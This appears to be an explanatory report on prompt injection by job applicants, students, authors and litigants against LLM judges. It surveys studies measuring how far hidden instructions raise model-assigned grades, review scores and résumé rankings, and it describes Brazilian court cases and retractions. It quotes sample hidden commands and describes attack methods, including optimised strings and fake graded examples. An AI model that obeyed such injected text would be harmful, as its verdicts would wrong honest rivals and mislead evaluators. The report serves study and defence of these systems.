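# Prompt injection by the party being evaluated: when candidates, authors and applicants write what an AI judge reads

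## What changes when the person being judged writes what the judge reads?

In self-interested prompt injection, a person whose work is being assessed by a large language model (LLM) cheats by adding text to it that steers the model towards a better verdict. The person may be a job applicant, a student, or a researcher submitting a paper or applying for a grant. An LLM is a program that continues a text by predicting its next token (a word or part of a word). Because LLMs can follow instructions in ordinary language, an organisation can set one to assess documents by describing what a good document looks like. Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Important You should give me full credits!* that teachers can now build an automatic grader from a written rubric, without a large set of already graded answers.

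An LLM judge is an LLM that scores, ranks, or accepts and rejects submitted text. The submitter is the party under evaluation, who writes the text, and the evaluator is the employer, journal, school, agency, auditor or court that uses the judge. The judge often handles only one step of a longer procedure, and its verdict can be a number, a place in a list, a yes or no, or a paragraph that a human decision-maker reads later. In hiring, for instance, *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI* (Akdemir and Levy, 2025) describes LLMs that extract qualifications from a résumé or summarise how well a candidate matches a vacancy. Akdemir and Levy, who work at the job site Indeed, give examples of real résumés written to make such a model overestimate the candidate.

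### One stream of tokens

The evaluator's software combines the instructions, the rubric and the submission into a prompt, which it sends to the model as one sequence of tokens. Li and colleagues, following common practice in automatic grading, put the student's answer in the middle, with the evaluator's text on both sides. The software can add labels to show where the submission starts and stops, but those labels are also tokens in the same sequence.

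Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database executes it. Programmers largely solved that problem with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine treats anything entered in the form as a value. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that LLMs have no equivalent, because they only predict the next token and have no internal distinction between instructions and data. Developers can make attacks less likely to succeed by training a model to prioritise the evaluator's instructions or by marking the untrusted text more clearly, but neither measure guarantees that the model won't follow instructions in that text. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fix prompt injection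 as completely as parameterised queries fixed SQL injection.

Prompt injection means exploiting that missing boundary by placing text in a model's input to make it do something other than the task its operator set. The attacker can type the text in as the model's user, which is direct injection, or put it in a document that the model processes for someone else, which is indirect injection. David C illustrates the indirect kind with a recruiter's system that scores CVs, one of which contains a hidden instruction to approve the candidate.

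### Planted text and invited text

Most research on indirect injection concerns a different case. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes the attacker as a third party who tampers with a resource, such as a web page or an email, that an assistant will later consult. The person harmed is often the assistant's own user, whose private files leak or who gets a false summary.

That attacker's injected text has no effect unless the assistant retrieves it from among everything else it could consult. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) found in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* that, across eleven standard document collections, ordinary queries never retrieved malicious text unless the attacker had optimised it for retrieval. The assistant must also have something the attacker can exploit, such as access to a mailbox or permission to run code.

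A submitter doesn't need to find a way to get the document read, because the evaluator asked for it and has to read it to do its job. Nor does the submitter need the judge to steal data, use a tool or exceed its permissions, because a grade is the judge's normal output. An LLM judge is therefore worth attacking even if it has no internet access or memory and can only print a number between one and ten.

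One of the more sensible pieces of advice about prompt injection doesn't work for an AI judge. David C passes on a rule of thumb from an exchange between two developers, Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. This works well for an email assistant, because a stranger has no right to send files from someone else's account, and an assistant reading the stranger's email shouldn't be able to either. But a job applicant has no authority to decide who gets an interview, so under this rule a model reading her résumé couldn't say whether she should get one. Restricting what the model can do limits the damage elsewhere in the evaluator's systems, but it doesn't protect the verdict.

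Security catalogues tend to group attacks by the person being judged with other prompt injections. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, a list of attack scenarios from a software-security foundation, includes a résumé that wins a positive recommendation whatever its actual contents, alongside a doctored document in a company repository and a compromised email assistant. The grouping is reasonable because the mechanism is the same, but it hides the difference in who attacks and why. *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2025) makes a more useful distinction between a "content-author attack", in which whoever wrote the assessed text puts the hostile material into it, and an attack on the evaluator's own prompt template. Submitters can usually carry out only the first kind, while a corrupt employee or an intruder could carry out the second.

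### The threat model

Write the judge as a function:

V = J(r, x)

Here x is the submission, r is the evaluator's rubric together with any other instructions, and V is the verdict. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general form, R = P(X, C), where X can hold one sample, two to compare, or a longer list to rank, and C is the whole context of the evaluation. The shorter form is enough for most purposes, but it is slightly misleading because the comma suggests that the judge receives r and x separately. The difficulty is that the model processes r and x joined end to end, so a sentence inside x can work as if it belonged to r.

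Suppose the submitter adds some text d to an honest submission. The gain from doing so is

J(r, x + d) − J(r, x)

A rise in the verdict that comes from d is unearned, because x itself has not improved. Li and colleagues define their attacker's objective in almost exactly this way, as finding the one string that produces the largest total gain when added to many students' answers to many questions. They criticise an earlier study for counting an attack as successful when it made the grader less accurate. The criticism is fair, because students want higher marks, not just inaccurate ones. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) sets up the same subtraction for peer review by having models review a set of papers, then review the same papers again with an embedded instruction, keeping the models and the review prompt fixed.

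Four conditions define the threat.

The submitter controls x, which for a job applicant is the words, layout and structure of the entire file. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) stress this in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, because screening software usually extracts the text from a PDF before passing it to a model, and the extracted text may not match what a person sees on the page.

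The submitter also has a stake in V. This separates the problem from ordinary computer crime, where a defender has to ask who would bother to attack. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, includes an interest in a high score in the definition of an applicant. Everyone who submits has a motive to cheat, though most people with such a motive don't act on it.

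The submitter can add content that the evaluator will not notice. In Zhang and colleagues' account, the applicant hides this content from human readers but leaves it readable by the machine. Hiding it matters less where no human looks. In Li and colleagues' model, the student just attaches a string to an answer without disguising it, which may be enough in a fully automatic system.

Finally, the submitter usually cannot query J beforehand. The student submits once, sees at most a final score, and does not know the grading model, its instructions or the rubric. Zhang and colleagues' applicant knows that automated screening is common but cannot observe or test the employer's system. Evaluators sometimes withhold this information deliberately. Bicakci wants funding agencies to keep both the model and the rubric confidential so that applicants cannot tailor proposals to the model's tendencies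 in ways that weaken the science.

A submitter who cannot query J can still rehearse on another model. One of Li and colleagues' attacks uses a second LLM to draft a string, tests it on practice questions with a commercially available model as grader, keeps it if the average score rises, and repeats. The final string is then inserted into answers to questions that were not used to develop it. A submitter who does this is assuming that the evaluator's judge resembles the stand-in, which may be reasonable because only a handful of model families are widely used.

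Prompt injection harms honest rivals, who lose relative standing and, in some procedures, the place they would have won. The evaluator hires, publishes or funds based on a false verdict, and may never find out because an inflated score looks like any other. The harm also reaches people who rely on the verdict but had no part in it, such as a journal's readers or an employer who trusts a diploma. In schools, it can even reach the student who cheats. Li and colleagues note that inflated grades mislead teachers about what their students have mastered, and a teacher who thinks a class understands a topic will move on.

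### Orders, false evidence and boasting

Suppose a job requires five years' experience with a particular database system, and an applicant has two. She could try to persuade the judge in at least three ways.

A job applicant could add a line to her résumé, invisible to the recruiter, that instructs the model to recommend her. This is instruction injection, in which the added text is a command to the judge about what to do or decide. She could instead hide a list of technologies she has never used, or a job she never held. This is data injection, which gives the judge more information to consider but no commands. Or she could write openly at the top of the page that she is an outstanding engineer who learns new systems in weeks. This is open persuasion, which a recruiter can see, discount, and ask her about at interview.

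An order competes with the evaluator's rubric, while a false job history leaves the rubric in force and corrupts the evidence. A judge fooled by invented experience is still doing the task its operator set, so data injection doesn't fit neatly into the usual definition of prompt injection. Even a judge that ignored every order in a submission would be vulnerable to it. Zhang and colleagues still count it as prompt injection because more than nine in ten of the hidden insertions they detected contained no instruction. They detected insertions in about 1% of nearly 200,000 real résumés.

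A person being judged by an LLM can try to give the judge instructions as well as false evidence, which is the older trick. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), a study of Estonian essays, notes that people can game any automated measure, for example by stuffing an essay with synonyms to raise its score for varied vocabulary. The same study notes that instructions in the input can be inadvertent as well as malicious. A scholarly article about prompt injection may well quote some, so finding an instruction in a submission does not by itself prove that anyone tried to cheat.

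Researchers do not use the term "prompt injection" consistently, which makes their results hard to compare. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, define it as subtle self-promotional text that adds no new qualifications. They test a "descriptive" version, a single sentence praising the candidate, and an "instructive" version that tells the model how to classify the candidate. The instructive sentence is instruction injection by any definition. The sentence of praise, if a recruiter can see it, is open persuasion, and many honest résumés contain something like it. An invented degree in hidden text falls outside Baxi and colleagues' definition because it adds a qualification, but it is a central case for Zhang and colleagues. Success rates for "prompt injection" in one study are therefore weak evidence about the behaviour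 counted in the other.

Bicakci classifies the threats differently, separating hidden instructions from "applicant gaming", which means writing a proposal around the model's known biases or the keywords it favours. Gaming can happen in the open, with every word true, and still produce a verdict that has little to do with merit. There is probably no clear point at which writing well for a reader becomes exploiting a flaw in the reader, whereas hiding instructions is a definite act that an evaluator can prohibit.

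### Ranking and threshold decisions

Whom an injection harms, and how much, depends on how the evaluator uses V. Submitters compete for a fixed number of places in a ranking decision, while in a threshold decision each submission passes or fails against a fixed standard, so in principle everybody can pass.

The distinction between competing for limited places and meeting a fixed standard is older than LLM judges. Liu, Garg and Borgs (2021) complain in *Strategic ranking* that machine-learning research on people who game classifiers had mostly treated each case in isolation, even though many of its motivating examples were competitions. Berkeley admits about 15% of its applicants, big computer-science conferences accept about 20% of submissions, and a job opening goes to one person. The number of places stays the same even if every applicant improves. In their model, an applicant at rank θ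 gets in with probability λ(θ), and the average of λ over all ranks must equal the school's capacity, ρ, so raising one applicant's chances lowers someone else's. A threshold rule, which accepts x whenever J(r, x) reaches t, has no such constraint.

When submissions are ranked for a limited number of places, a successful injection pushes the honest submitter just above the cut to just below it. When everyone who meets a fixed threshold passes, the injection lets an unqualified submitter through without making anyone else fail. The loss then falls on the evaluator and anyone who relies on the result.

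An evaluator can rank submissions by scoring them one at a time and sorting the scores, or by having the judge compare them all in one prompt. Baxi and colleagues used the second method in their experiments, where the model received ten résumés together and had to put them in strict order. The verdict, J(r, x₁, …, x₁₀), then depends on every submission, so a sentence injected into one résumé can also try to influence how the judge compares that applicant with the others. Baxi and colleagues' instructive sentence told the model to treat its candidate as superior to all the other applicants.

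Many procedures use one kind and then the other. An employer may reject everyone who falls short of a minimum and then rank the rest. School-leaving marks are awarded against a standard, and a few months later universities use them to rank applicants for places.

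## Who has a reason to inject, and how many submitters do?

Every submitter wants a good verdict, but cheating for one isn't worthwhile for all of them. Someone who weighed the matter coldly would inject when

Δ · B > q · F + c

Here Δ is how much the injection raises the chance of success, B is what success is worth to the submitter, q is the chance that somebody catches the injection, F is the penalty, and c is the effort. Adding a hidden line to a document takes minutes, so c is small and the decision depends mostly on the other four quantities. Submitters usually have to guess Δ and q.

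### How large a penalty has to be

Brazilian courts have begun to fine people who hide instructions in their filings, and in at least two cases in 2026 the fine was 10% of the value of the case. Suppose a litigant claims an amount B, would receive all of it on winning, and must pay 0.1B if the court finds the injection. If injecting raises the chance of winning by Δ and the chance of detection is q, then injecting pays when Δ > 0.1q, ignoring effort and other sanctions. The fine therefore deters only if q is more than ten times Δ. To deter an injection that adds 5 percentage points, the court would have to detect more than 50% of attempts. An injection that adds more than 10 points would be worth trying even if the court caught every attempt.

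Assuming that a winner gets the whole claim overstates the gain from injecting. If a win typically brings in half the claim, the detection rate needed to deter a 5-point injection falls to 25%. A lawyer who has to pay the fine personally gains even less, because she receives only her fee. If that fee is 30% of the whole claim, the same fine deters her once the detection rate passes 15%.

Professional discipline can matter much more than the fine. A lawyer on a 30% fee with a claim of R$842,000 (Brazilian reais) would gain about R$12,600 on average from an injection that adds 5 percentage points to her chance of winning. A flat fine of R$5,000 wouldn't deter her even if she were certain to be caught. If she also faced a month's suspension that cost her R$20,000 in lost work, a detection rate of about 50% would be enough. If she stood to lose R$1 million in future earnings, a little over 1%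 would do. These incomes are invented, but the threat to a lawyer's licence clearly remains serious even when claims are large enough to make a flat fine trivial.

Lawyers also file many documents. If each injected filing has an independent 5% chance of discovery, a lawyer who injects prompts into twenty filings has a 64% chance of being caught at least once. The filings stay on record, so a court can recheck them later with a better detector.

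A litigant who is fined still has her original case, but a job applicant caught injecting will probably lose a job she might have won honestly. Suppose her honest chance is p, injecting raises it by Δ if undetected, and the probability of detection is q. If injecting takes no effort and carries no fine, it improves her overall chance only when (1 − q)(p + Δ) > p, or q < Δ/(p + Δ). For an applicant with a 2% chance who could gain 2 points, the break-even detection rate is 50%. For one with a 40% chance and the same gain, it is under 5%. The temptation should therefore be greatest among people who expect to fail anyway, since they have less to lose than strong candidates.

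### Hidden instructions in Brazilian courts

Brazil's courts have a backlog of about 80 million cases, and 60% of the courts used some kind of AI in 2025, according to a survey cited in a BBC News Brasil report carried by Correio Braziliense. The National Council of Justice, which oversees the courts, requires human review of AI output and forbids fully automated decisions. A lawyer who injects a prompt is therefore usually trying to influence a summary or draft that a judge will read, or the opposing side's software.

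The case that drew attention to the practice came from a labour court in Parauapebas, in the northern state of Pará, in May 2026. Two lawyers had filed a claim with white text on a white background telling any AI to contest the claim superficially and leave the documents unchallenged. Because defendants, not courts, contest claims, the most natural target was the opposing lawyer's AI tool. *Prompt injection em petições deflagra multas a advogados*, an Estado de Minas article promoting a company's injection detector, notes that the text could also have affected the court's AI tool.

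The judge held the two lawyers jointly liable for a fine of R$84,200, or 10% of the case value. The defendant had never responded to the claim, so the hidden text did no harm, but Showmetech, a technology site, reports that the judge considered the offence complete as soon as the lawyers filed the document. The client still won part of the claim, according to an article from the Mato Grosso bar association, OAB-MT. The Pará bar also suspended both lawyers for 30 days as a precaution.

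More cases soon followed. The Superior Tribunal de Justiça (STJ), the highest court for most questions of federal law, opened an internal inquiry on 20 May. In September one of its panels found a hidden instruction to read a criminal appeal in the defence's favour, and reported it to the bar and federal prosecutors. On the same day another panel fined a municipality 10% of the case value over a hidden instruction in an appeal its attorney had signed. The municipality's position comes closest to the first calculation above, because it was a litigant and its fine was proportional to the value of the case.

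The Supremo Tribunal Federal (STF), Brazil's supreme court, had its first case in late September. Macia (2026), in *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso*, reports that the lawyer admitted the strategy and that Justice Cristiano Zanin denied using AI for his votes. Days later, Justice Alexandre de Moraes fined another lawyer, who represents a defendant in the prosecutions over the attacks of 8 January 2023 on government buildings. According to Agência Brasil's *Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema* (2026), that lawyer said a colleague had written the document and he had only filed it. Moraes didn't accept that the lawyer was unaware of what it contained.

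The lawyers in these cases, and one in Ibirité in the state of Minas Gerais, gave quite different accounts of themselves:

| Court | What the hidden text asked an AI to do | Court sanction | The lawyers' explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour court, Parauapebas | Contest the claim weakly | 10% of case value, paid jointly | They wanted to protect the client from AI |
| State court, Ibirité | Summarise in the claimant's favour | R$8,100 | Accidental "technical residue" |
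| STF, Zanin's case | Grant the appeal | Two monthly minimum wages | Admitted it, citing "anguish" |
| STF, Moraes's case | Refuse all commands | R$5,000 | A colleague wrote the document |

It is hard to believe that the command in the Ibirité case was an accident, because the bank's lawyers found it on all 20 pages of an appeal. An accident is more plausible in a large firm. A São Paulo firm whose 2025 petition contained a hidden request for several favourable orders said that many people had worked on its filings and that it was investigating where the text came from.

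Guidance from CIJMG (2026), a research body of the Minas Gerais courts, separates negligent use of AI from prompt injection, which it calls inherently deliberate. A lawyer who carelessly files a template containing someone else's hidden command doesn't fit either description well. According to a summary of the guidance by TJAC (2026), the state court of Acre, a hidden prompt can amount to bad-faith litigation, an offence against the dignity of justice and, in the gravest cases, criminal procedural fraud.

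Bar associations can also act fast. In Rondônia, the bar suspended a lawyer under investigation before it had received the court's formal notice (Rondônia Dinâmica, 2026). The risk of suspension makes the expected penalty for lawyers much larger than the fines alone, but it does little to deter a client who never learns what his lawyer hid in the file.

These cases don't show how common the practice is, because courts know only about the attempts they caught and nobody has searched a representative sample of filings. Dierle Nunes, a law professor who warned about hidden commands in 2025, calls the known cases the tip of the iceberg. He may be right, but a run of discoveries could also mean that courts have started looking. Galileu, a tool developed by a labour court in Porto Alegre, caught the Parauapebas text, and OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court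 AI System* (2026) credits the same tool with a detection in Bahia. The STJ's presidency has ordered staff to certify attempts in the case record, which should eventually make detected attempts easier to count.

### Hidden text in 196,682 résumés

The best count comes from hiring. Zhang and colleagues worked with hireEZ, a recruitment platform, and searched two sets of résumés from its systems. The first set had 83,277 résumés from a candidate-matching product and covered July 2024 to November 2025. The second had 113,405 résumés from several employers' applicant-tracking systems (databases for managing applications) and covered July 2019 to December 2025.

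Their detector first looked for text that a person would struggle to see, then asked an LLM whether someone had put it there to manipulate screening. It flagged 993 résumés in the matching product (1.19%) and 1,037 in the tracking systems (0.91%), or 2,030 in all.

Zhang and colleagues call this a conservative lower bound because the detector must miss some injections. That claim is a little too strong, since manual checks upheld only about 86% of the flags, which would bring the combined rate down to roughly 0.9%. The researchers also found nothing hidden in 100 résumés that two different detectors had passed, but a sample that small can't rule out hidden text in as many as 3% of such résumés. About 1% is a fair estimate of the rate of hidden text this method can find, and the true rate might be a few times higher.

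Most of this text was data injection, mainly hidden lists of skills, which accounted for 90.5% of the flagged résumés in the matching product and 95.7% in the tracking systems. That leaves around 140 résumés with an instruction to the model, or about one in 1,400. These instructions were crude and readable, and the researchers found none of the machine-optimised strings used in academic attacks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that hidden keywords are more reliable because screening software often sorts a résumé into fields such as skills and education, and an instruction to hire the applicant may be lost when it does.

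In the tracking systems, the half-yearly injection rate stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to late 2023, jumped to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the matching product, it fell from about 1.5% in mid-2024 to about 1.0% by late 2025. These declines don't match the paper's abstract, which reports a noticeable increase over the past one to two years. The estimated number of injected résumés in the matching product still grew, because the total number of résumés grew faster than the rate fell.

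Applicants were hiding keywords in 2019, before employers commonly screened with LLMs, to get past older software that searched for particular words. By late 2025 the rate in the tracking systems was back within its old range. Much of the 1% is therefore probably an old habit that also works on LLMs, rather than a response to them. Hidden instructions may be a response to LLM judges. They made up 9.5% of injections in the newer dataset and 4.3% in the longer one, but this is weak evidence of growth because the two datasets also draw on different applicants.

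Zhang and colleagues attribute the 2024 jump to publicity about prompt injection, and suspect that applicants later grew more cautious as employers learned about it. Both explanations are reasonable guesses, but the study doesn't test either.

Differences between groups were modest. People with master's degrees had higher rates than those with bachelor's degrees in both datasets (1.26% against 1.07% in the matching product). People with PhDs had the lowest rate, at just under 0.6%, but that figure is based on only twelve flagged résumés. Entry-level and executive candidates had above-average rates, and managers had the lowest. In the matching product, the rate was 1.29% for Asia, 1.23% for Europe and 1.01% for North America. Technology workers accounted for the most cases because there were so many of them, but their rate was close to average.

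The seniority pattern loosely fits the incentive explanation, since people looking for a first job have little to lose and executives have a lot to gain. But well over 98% of résumés in each of these groups had no detected injection, so an applicant's group is almost no evidence of whether that applicant injected. Zhang and colleagues warn employers against using the figures to prejudge applicants.

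The study's limits matter more than the exact percentage. It counts only hidden text, so it misses applicants who openly invent a job. It has no hiring outcomes, so it can't show whether any injection worked. It also can't establish what the applicant intended, because a person who downloads a template or pays someone to write a résumé may send out hidden keywords without knowing they are there. The detector can find signs that somebody meant to conceal the text, but it can't identify that person. Identical passages across unrelated résumés would point to shared templates, but the study doesn't report searching for them.

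### What submitters say they were doing

One case of prompt injection in academic publishing was clearly deliberate. On 19 November 2026, the publisher Taylor & Francis announced the retraction of an article in *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering* by five academics at Northeast Forestry University in China. Readers had found hidden text in it asking for a positive review without criticism. According to the retraction notice, quoted in Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by journal after investigation*, the authors confirmed adding the prompt to a revised version of the manuscript. The journal had published the article with the hidden text still in it, so the authors escaped detection before acceptance and were penalised only later.

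Other authors may remove the hidden prompt before their paper appears in a journal. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes a preprint, a version of a paper posted before publication, in which the research sleuth Nick Brown found a request for a good review hidden inside a figure. The journal version doesn't contain the request, so anyone searching only published articles would have missed it.

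Some authors say they hid prompts to guard against reviewers who hand the reviewing to a chatbot. In July 2025 people found hidden prompts in 18 manuscripts on a preprint site. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) reports that one author planned to withdraw the paper, while another defended the prompt as a legitimate test of whether reviewers were following the rules. The science website FirstPrinciples describes a similar defence, that the prompt protected against inattentive reviewers who rely on LLMs.

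This defence rests on a legitimate worry, since an author can spend years on a paper and then have a reviewer paste it into a chatbot. But an author who only wanted to expose such a reviewer could ask the model for something harmless and recognisable, or ask it to decline the review. Lin similarly objects that prompts that consistently ask for a positive judgement look like attempts to influence the assessment (reported in Tomorrow's Publisher, *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review*, 2026).

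One way to test a stated motive is to ask what would have happened if the model had obeyed. The Parauapebas lawyers said they wanted to protect their client from AI, and perhaps they feared that the other side would use it to generate objections automatically. But if an AI had obeyed them, the defendant would have had a weak defence, which would have done much more for their client than protect it. In Moraes's case, a model that followed the hidden text would have refused to work, and someone might have had to read the petition unaided. That would suit a person who distrusts automated reading, but the lawyer didn't give that reason, and the court treated the text as an attempt to get around its system.

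Nearly all of these explanations come from people who had already been caught and had a strong reason to give the most forgivable one. Zhang and colleagues had the résumés but no statements from the applicants, so it isn't known how many job seekers hide text because they think a machine will reject them unfairly.

### Why so few, if everyone has a motive?

If injection takes little effort and is rarely detected, the inequality seems to predict far more cheating than 1%. Part of the explanation is that the 1% counts only hidden text. An applicant willing to lie about her skills can do it in visible text, which the judge also reads, and leave nothing hidden to be discovered. She needs to hide only what a human reader would reject, such as an instruction to the model or a list of every keyword in the job advert. Hidden text could therefore be rare even if dishonest résumés are common.

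Submitters may also expect little benefit. An applicant doesn't know whether an LLM will read her résumé, whether its verdict will count, or whether an injection would work. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that a model's verdict matters, and that an injection would then add 10 points, her expected gain is only 3 points. In a competition, that gain also depends on how many rivals inject. Almost nobody used sophisticated attacks, which suggests that applicants were copying tips rather than studying the judge.

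For a submitter with a good chance of succeeding honestly, even a small risk of exposure can outweigh a 3-point gain. Many other people won't cheat whatever the odds. The inequality has no term for conscience. Adding it to c as a deterrent that varies from person to person would make the inequality fit any rate of injection. No study has asked a sample of submitters what they believed about detection and reward and then checked their submissions, so the evidence doesn't show how much of the restraint comes from honesty and how much from fear or ignorance.

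It matters why people don't inject, because ignorance is the least stable reason. Honest people will mostly stay honest when a trick becomes famous, but people who hadn't heard of it, or doubted that it worked, may try it. The jump in 2024 is consistent with that, and the later fall suggests that such a rise needn't be permanent.

Even at today's rates, an evaluator who receives many submissions should expect some to contain hidden text. If 1% of résumés contain it, a vacancy with 500 applicants would attract about five. The vacancy would also have roughly a 30% chance of attracting at least one résumé with an explicit instruction to the model.

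## How far can an injected instruction move a current model's verdict?

An injected instruction can make some language models give a submission their top mark, while others ignore it or even lower the mark. Researchers measure the effect by having a model judge the same submission with and without the instruction. Most of the injections they have tried are short and handwritten, like those found in real papers and court filings.

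### Student answers and essays

Li and colleagues collected 100 real student answers to each of 30 questions in artificial intelligence, essay writing, chemistry and earth science, and had five models grade them. Their simplest attack was a manually written instruction to give full marks. With no defence, it raised every mark given by Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, and the average increase was 40% to 83% of the mark range, depending on the subject. It raised 84% to 91% of the marks given by Gemini 3 Flash, a newer commercial model from Google. It raised fewer than 10% of the marks given by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and in some subjects that model's average mark fell slightly.

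Claude was much easier to fool with examples. In this attack, the student's answer came with 32 other answers, each labelled as worth full marks, and this raised between 20% and 72% of Claude's marks. The examples teach the grader a false standard without giving it an order. Many automatic graders learn their standard from sample answers in the prompt, so false ones can pass for a normal part of the task. This attack is less practical than a single sentence, though, because a student would struggle to fit 32 graded examples into an answer box with a word limit.

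Strings that a second LLM drafted and refined against practice questions generally did worse than the handwritten instruction. Li and colleagues think this is because that LLM saw only scores, which don't show why a string failed.

Across all attacks and graders, 56.9% of attempts raised the mark. That average is not much use to a school, because it combines results from a small model that followed the injected instruction every time and a commercial one that hardly ever followed a direct instruction.

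Li and colleagues also tested two defences. With a warning in the grading prompt, the handwritten instruction still raised 56% of Gemini 3 Flash's marks, while a separate detection model cut that to 22%. The 22% figure is somewhat optimistic because it is calculated as if each flagged answer got the mark it would have received without the injection. An evaluator can't know that mark unless it can remove the injected text cleanly.

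The Estonian trial in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* was much smaller. The researchers added one sentence demanding the maximum score to 100 randomly chosen ninth-grade essays and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grade them with no warning in the prompt. The essays gained an average of 6.43 points out of 27. Every essay gained at least 2 points, and one gained 16.

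The paper describes most of these gains as small, which is hard to accept because the average gain was more than twice the 2.94 points by which GPT-4.1's marks typically differed from the human average on the full set of ninth-grade essays. GPT-4.1's marks were also generous before any injection. They averaged about 17.8 points on those essays, so a typical essay had only about 9 points left to gain. If the 100 essays were typical of the full set, the average gain was about 70% of the points still available.

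### Papers and AI reviewers

In *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, Keuper (2025) had ten models review 1,000 papers submitted to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference. Keuper told the models in the prompt that the conference accepts fewer than a quarter of submissions. Keuper counted a rating of 6 (borderline accept) or higher as acceptance, and 43% of the original human ratings met that threshold.

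Even without an injection, most of the models accepted far more papers than the human reviewers did. Keuper writes in the abstract that many accepted more than 95% of papers, but only two of the ten did, and another four accepted between 85% and 94%. After Keuper added a hidden request for high scores, the acceptance rate rose from 94% to 100% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 54% to 100% for GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model.

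A generous baseline can make an easily manipulated model look safe. Mistral Medium accepted 99% of papers without an injection and 100% with one asking for high scores. When Keuper injected a request for low scores instead, the acceptance rate fell to zero. The model was following the injected text almost perfectly, but its acceptance rate had little room to rise. An evaluator who corrected the leniency with a stricter rubric might therefore make the injection problem much more visible.

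Three open models in the same experiment accepted between 6% and 14% of papers and barely reacted to either request. But more than half of their ratings were invalid, such as a 4 on a scale that has no 4, so they would be no use to a conference as reviewers. Keuper speculates that a model's ability to follow instructions precisely also makes it easier to manipulate.

*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* tested 12 newer models on 898 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, using one blunt, hidden command and no defence. The study counted only papers that a model had first rated below 8 out of 10, because the others had little room to rise. This is sensible, but the success rates are easy to misread because they apply only to those lower-rated papers, not to all 898.

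For ICLR papers from 2023, injection raised the ratings of 92% of the papers that GPT-4o-mini had first rated below 8, in each case to 8 or higher. About 70% of all papers had started below 8, so injection moved roughly 64% of all papers from below 8 to 8 or higher. With Llama-3.3-70B, injection raised the rating of every paper first rated below 8, but there were only about ten of these, so it affected about 3% of the verdicts.

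GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, resisted much better. It rated 88% to 97% of papers below 8, depending on the conference, which left plenty of room for increases. The injection raised only 7% to 13% of those ratings, and at most 5% reached 8 or above. But newer models weren't always safer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the most recent in the study, raised about three-quarters of its low ratings, much like the two older Gemini models.

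GPT-5.4 resisted one command, of a kind that developers have known about for years. On Gemini 3 Flash, moving the same command to another part of the paper raised the share of low-rated papers reaching a score of 8 from about 70% to 87%. Changing the wording had a larger effect. A real author needs only one wording that works, so testing a single sentence can seriously underestimate the risk.

GPT-5.4 also made fewer negative comments on about a third of the low-rated papers after the injection, far more than the share whose ratings rose. The command may have softened some reviews without changing their ratings, which would matter to an editor who reads the text and ignores the number. The drop could also be random variation, because the number of comments will often fall when a model reviews a slightly different file.

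### Higher scores and changed decisions

A model can raise a score without changing its decision. *When Reject Turns into Accept* (Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 kinds of injection on 13 models, each of which scored papers from 0 to 35. It used 200 documents for the open models but only 50 for the commercial ones. Fifteen of those 50 were empty conference templates, so the commercial results rest on few real papers.

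One injection raised GPT-5-mini's average score by 1.84 points, but none of the 15 injections changed how many papers it accepted. The most effective injection against Gemini 2.5 Pro raised its average score by 2.54 points and its acceptance rate by 13 percentage points, or about six papers. The open model Mistral Small was much more susceptible. One injection raised its average score by almost 14 points, and its acceptance rate rose by 86 percentage points, so it can't have accepted more than 14% of the papers beforehand.

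GPT-5-mini's 1.84 points could still matter in a ranking decision, where a small rise might move a paper past several closely matched rivals.

GPT-5-mini appears in four of these studies, with results that range from no change in its decisions to complete capture:

| Study | Task | What counts as success | Result for GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Grading answers | Any rise in the mark | 64% to 99% of marks rose after a handwritten instruction |
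| Keuper | Reviewing papers | A rating of 6 or more | Acceptance rose from 54% to 100% |
| *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* | Reviewing papers | A rating of 8 or more, for papers that began lower | 7% to 8% of those papers |
| Sahoo and colleagues | Reviewing papers | A change in the acceptance rate | No change under any of 15 attacks |

The studies disagree partly because they define success differently. An injection that raises a paper's score from 5 to 6 counts as a success for Keuper but not in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, while one that raises it from 6 to 8 counts only in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*. That can't be the whole explanation, because *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* found that only 10% to 20% of GPT-5-mini's low ratings rose at all.

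Wording may explain more of the difference. Keuper's hidden text praised the paper and asked for high scores, without telling the model to disregard its instructions. A model trained to resist blunt commands might still treat a softer request as relevant to its task. But Sahoo and colleagues tried several softer approaches on GPT-5-mini, and none changed its decisions. Their judge also had to score seven criteria and justify each score, which may have made it harder to influence than Keuper's, whose acceptance rate depended on one overall rating.

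These studies changed the wording, the rubric and the position of the injected text at once, so they can't show which of these protected the model. Passing one of them doesn't establish that a model is safe, since a different prompt could produce a very different result.

### When the submission is long

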